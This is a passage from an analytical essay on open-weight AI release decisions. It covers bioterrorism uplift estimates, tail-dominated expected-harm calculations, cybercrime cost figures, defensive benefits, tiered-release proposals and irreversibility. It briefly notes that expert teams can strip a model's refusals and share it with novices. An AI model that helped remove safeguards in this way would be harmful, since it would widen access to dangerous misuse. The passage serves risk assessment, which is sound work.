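Luca Righetti, a senior author on Hong and colleagues' trial, worked through a more realistic case in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considered what would follow if a trial found that AI raised from 1 to 11 percent the share of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree who could make a virus as complex as influenza. He also assumed that AI could help them plan an attack. These are his central estimates for individuals and very small groups.

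| Type of person | Number | Could make the virus | Would try in a year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The number of capable people whom the authorities would not catch rises from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 percent, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. The sevenfold figure also assumes that willingness doubles among graduates and others, and the trial would provide no evidence for this. Without that assumption, Righetti's figures give only about a fourfold rise.

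Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median of 8,000, though they had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have influenced them.

Hong and colleagues' trial did not meet Righetti's condition, because its interval for the change in completing the core tasks had an upper limit of 6.9 percentage points, below the ten he assumed. But his figure was for graduates working for three months, whereas the trial tested a mixed group of novices for eight weeks with models from 2025.

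### Why the worst outcomes dominate

Suppose that a successful attack kills 10 people in 90 percent of cases, 1,000 people in 9.9 percent and a million people in 0.1 percent. The average is

(0.9 × 10) + (0.099 × 1,000) + (0.001 × 1,000,000) = 1,108 deaths.

The outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance contributes about nine-tenths of the average. If its chance were one in ten thousand, the average would fall to about 208 deaths. Nobody has enough data on such attacks to tell those two probabilities apart.

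Righetti ran into this problem with real estimates. Most of his sources implied an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths from an epidemic. Excluding the small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the range to 0.4 to 1.1 million. A developer should therefore report expected harm both with and without the most extreme outcomes, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on them.

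In cybercrime, common offenses may cause most of the harm instead. Anterola and colleagues estimated the yearly harm that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. They attributed $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion total to high-volume crimes such as phishing and simple malware, but they acknowledge that this split reflects how they built their estimate and is not an independent finding.

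### What defenders gain from a release

Security teams can use the same weights as attackers, so a developer estimating expected harm should subtract the harm this use prevents. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own systems to find flaws or respond to an attack, without depending on a few companies.

Anterola and colleagues' $67.9 billion estimate does not account for defense. They calculated that if defenders prevented 25, 50 or 75 percent of the added harm from the common crimes, the total would fall to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion from more sophisticated attacks. These percentages are hypothetical because nobody has measured how much harm defenders would prevent.

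Anterola and colleagues double the total to $135.8 billion for open weights. They say the factor of two is their own assumption and cite no source for it, so the result is not evidence that publishing weights doubles the harm. It also does not measure marginal risk, because they compare the model with a world without AI.

The benefits to defenders need a counterfactual as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release lets attackers do 40 more units of harm and that defenders use the released model to prevent 25. If defenders could have prevented 20 of those 25 with models they already had, the release adds only 5 units of prevention, and the net harm is 35 units rather than 15. When a tuned version is already public, releasing the base version helps defense only to the extent that security teams can do better with it than with the tuned version.

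In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) doubts that open weights favor defenders. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to protect everything, and many defenders don't trust AI tools enough to use them in critical systems. Zhang also cites an early poll suggesting that experts increasingly expect attackers to have the advantage in the short term. These concerns are a reason to measure the defensive benefit instead of assuming it. The benefit may still be large for some kinds of attack, because a defender who fixes a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the update.

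### Whether harms and benefits belong on one scale

Open weights have other benefits, including scientific research, private use of sensitive data and better tools for languages that large companies neglect. Their economic value is hard to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65 to €95 billion a year to the EU economy, and a study suggesting that open-source software eventually adds about 2.2 percent to national economies. The paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on open-weight AI, and neither figure measures what one more release would add.

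The argument for converting harms and benefits into money is that a release decision weighs lives against other benefits even if nobody states what a life is worth. Righetti used a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life, so 12,000 additional deaths a year come to roughly $100 billion. People who disagree can then say which number they dispute.

Critics can object that a single total hides who gains and who loses. A software company may profit from a release while strangers bear the risk of an attack. The total can also look more precise than it is. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and Anterola and colleagues report biological harm in casualties to avoid a disputed conversion to another unit.

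A break-even calculation avoids some of these difficulties. In the illustrative case, the release added 0.113 successes a year. If each success killed 1,000 people, that would be 113 expected deaths a year, or about $1 billion at Righetti's value. The developer can then ask whether the release would bring at least $1 billion a year in benefits that people couldn't get otherwise. Across the interval for the ratio, the break-even figure ranges from about $0.1 billion to $2.6 billion. The calculation shows how large the benefits would have to be, but not whether the people at risk would accept the exchange.

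### Proposed rules for releasing weights

Recent proposals mostly avoid a full calculation of harms and benefits. They differ in what they ask a developer to establish before publishing.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safer. Most models would remain open to everyone. For riskier ones, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, or researchers could work with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. This might suit base models fairly well, because researchers are among those with the most use for them. But a restricted download protects the public only until somebody leaks the files, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. It would also shut out many ordinary developers who want to fine-tune a base model.

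Zhang proposes that developers describe the misusers they are worried about before running any tests. Each profile covers technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The profiles supply the actor types for the harm formula, and they prevent a developer from testing a model with novices and then claiming that it is safe when experts use it. For base weights, technical skill and money matter most, because they determine whether someone can do the training that the base model lacks. The profiles improve the harm estimate but don't settle whether to release the model, because Zhang doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

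Tse and colleagues scale their scrutiny to a model's distance from the best closed models and set red lines. They also define an intermediate "yellow zone" for models that need safeguards and a restricted or staged release. They cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3, in which selected security partners tested the model before anyone could download it.

Their framework includes interactions between types of misuser, since a professional team can remove a model's refusals and share it with ordinary users. In the harm formula, one expert's work can therefore raise the success rate for thousands of novices. The same could happen with a base model if someone trained it to follow harmful instructions and published the result.

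Since distance from closed models is a poor measure of marginal risk, Tse and colleagues are more useful on base weights when they recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever post-training changes materially. A base version has had no post-training, so a developer following this advice could not simply reuse the tuned version's results.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards against hacking once a model completes AISI's 32-step network attack within a fixed computing budget. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run isn't enough. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets this requirement. The trigger also gives little guidance for open weights, because most of the safeguards a developer could strengthen no longer work once people have the files.

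### How irreversibility changes the burden of proof

A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't withdraw published ones. This makes waiting valuable if the developer will learn something in the meantime.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a release will bring 100 units of net benefit and a 10 percent chance that it will cause 500 units of net harm. Releasing now is worth

(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) = 40 units.

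Now suppose that waiting six months would cost 10 units of the benefit but reveal which case is true. The developer would then release only if the model was safe, and the expected value would be

0.9 × 90 = 81 units.

Waiting is better, even though an immediate release would do more good than harm on average. If the developer learned nothing in the six months and released the model anyway, the expected value would fall to (0.9 × 90) − (0.1 × 500) = 31 units. Irreversibility therefore justifies a delay only if it produces information or gives defenders time to prepare, and not an indefinite one.

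It also shifts the burden of proof toward the developer. A company can correct a mistaken judgment about a closed model, but before releasing open weights it needs good evidence that the added harm will be acceptably small. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A strict requirement to prove safety would therefore block every release. A more workable standard is for the developer to set a limit on added harm in advance and show that the upper end of its estimate falls below that limit. The limit would take earlier releases into account, so that small increments don't accumulate unnoticed.

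Publishing the tuned version first reduces how much additional misuse releasing the base version makes possible. But the base version may become more useful to misusers as public training methods improve, so tests on the day of release could understate what people will eventually do with it.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. Any hospital or security team that relied on them lost access overnight, while one running downloaded weights could have kept using them. However, the ability to switch off a closed model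 also lets a company stop criminals from using it.

Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Withholding only the base version would be a much smaller loss, because the hospital could still download the tuned version. It would mainly affect researchers who study what models learn in pretraining and developers who want to fine-tune a model without first undoing someone else's post-training.
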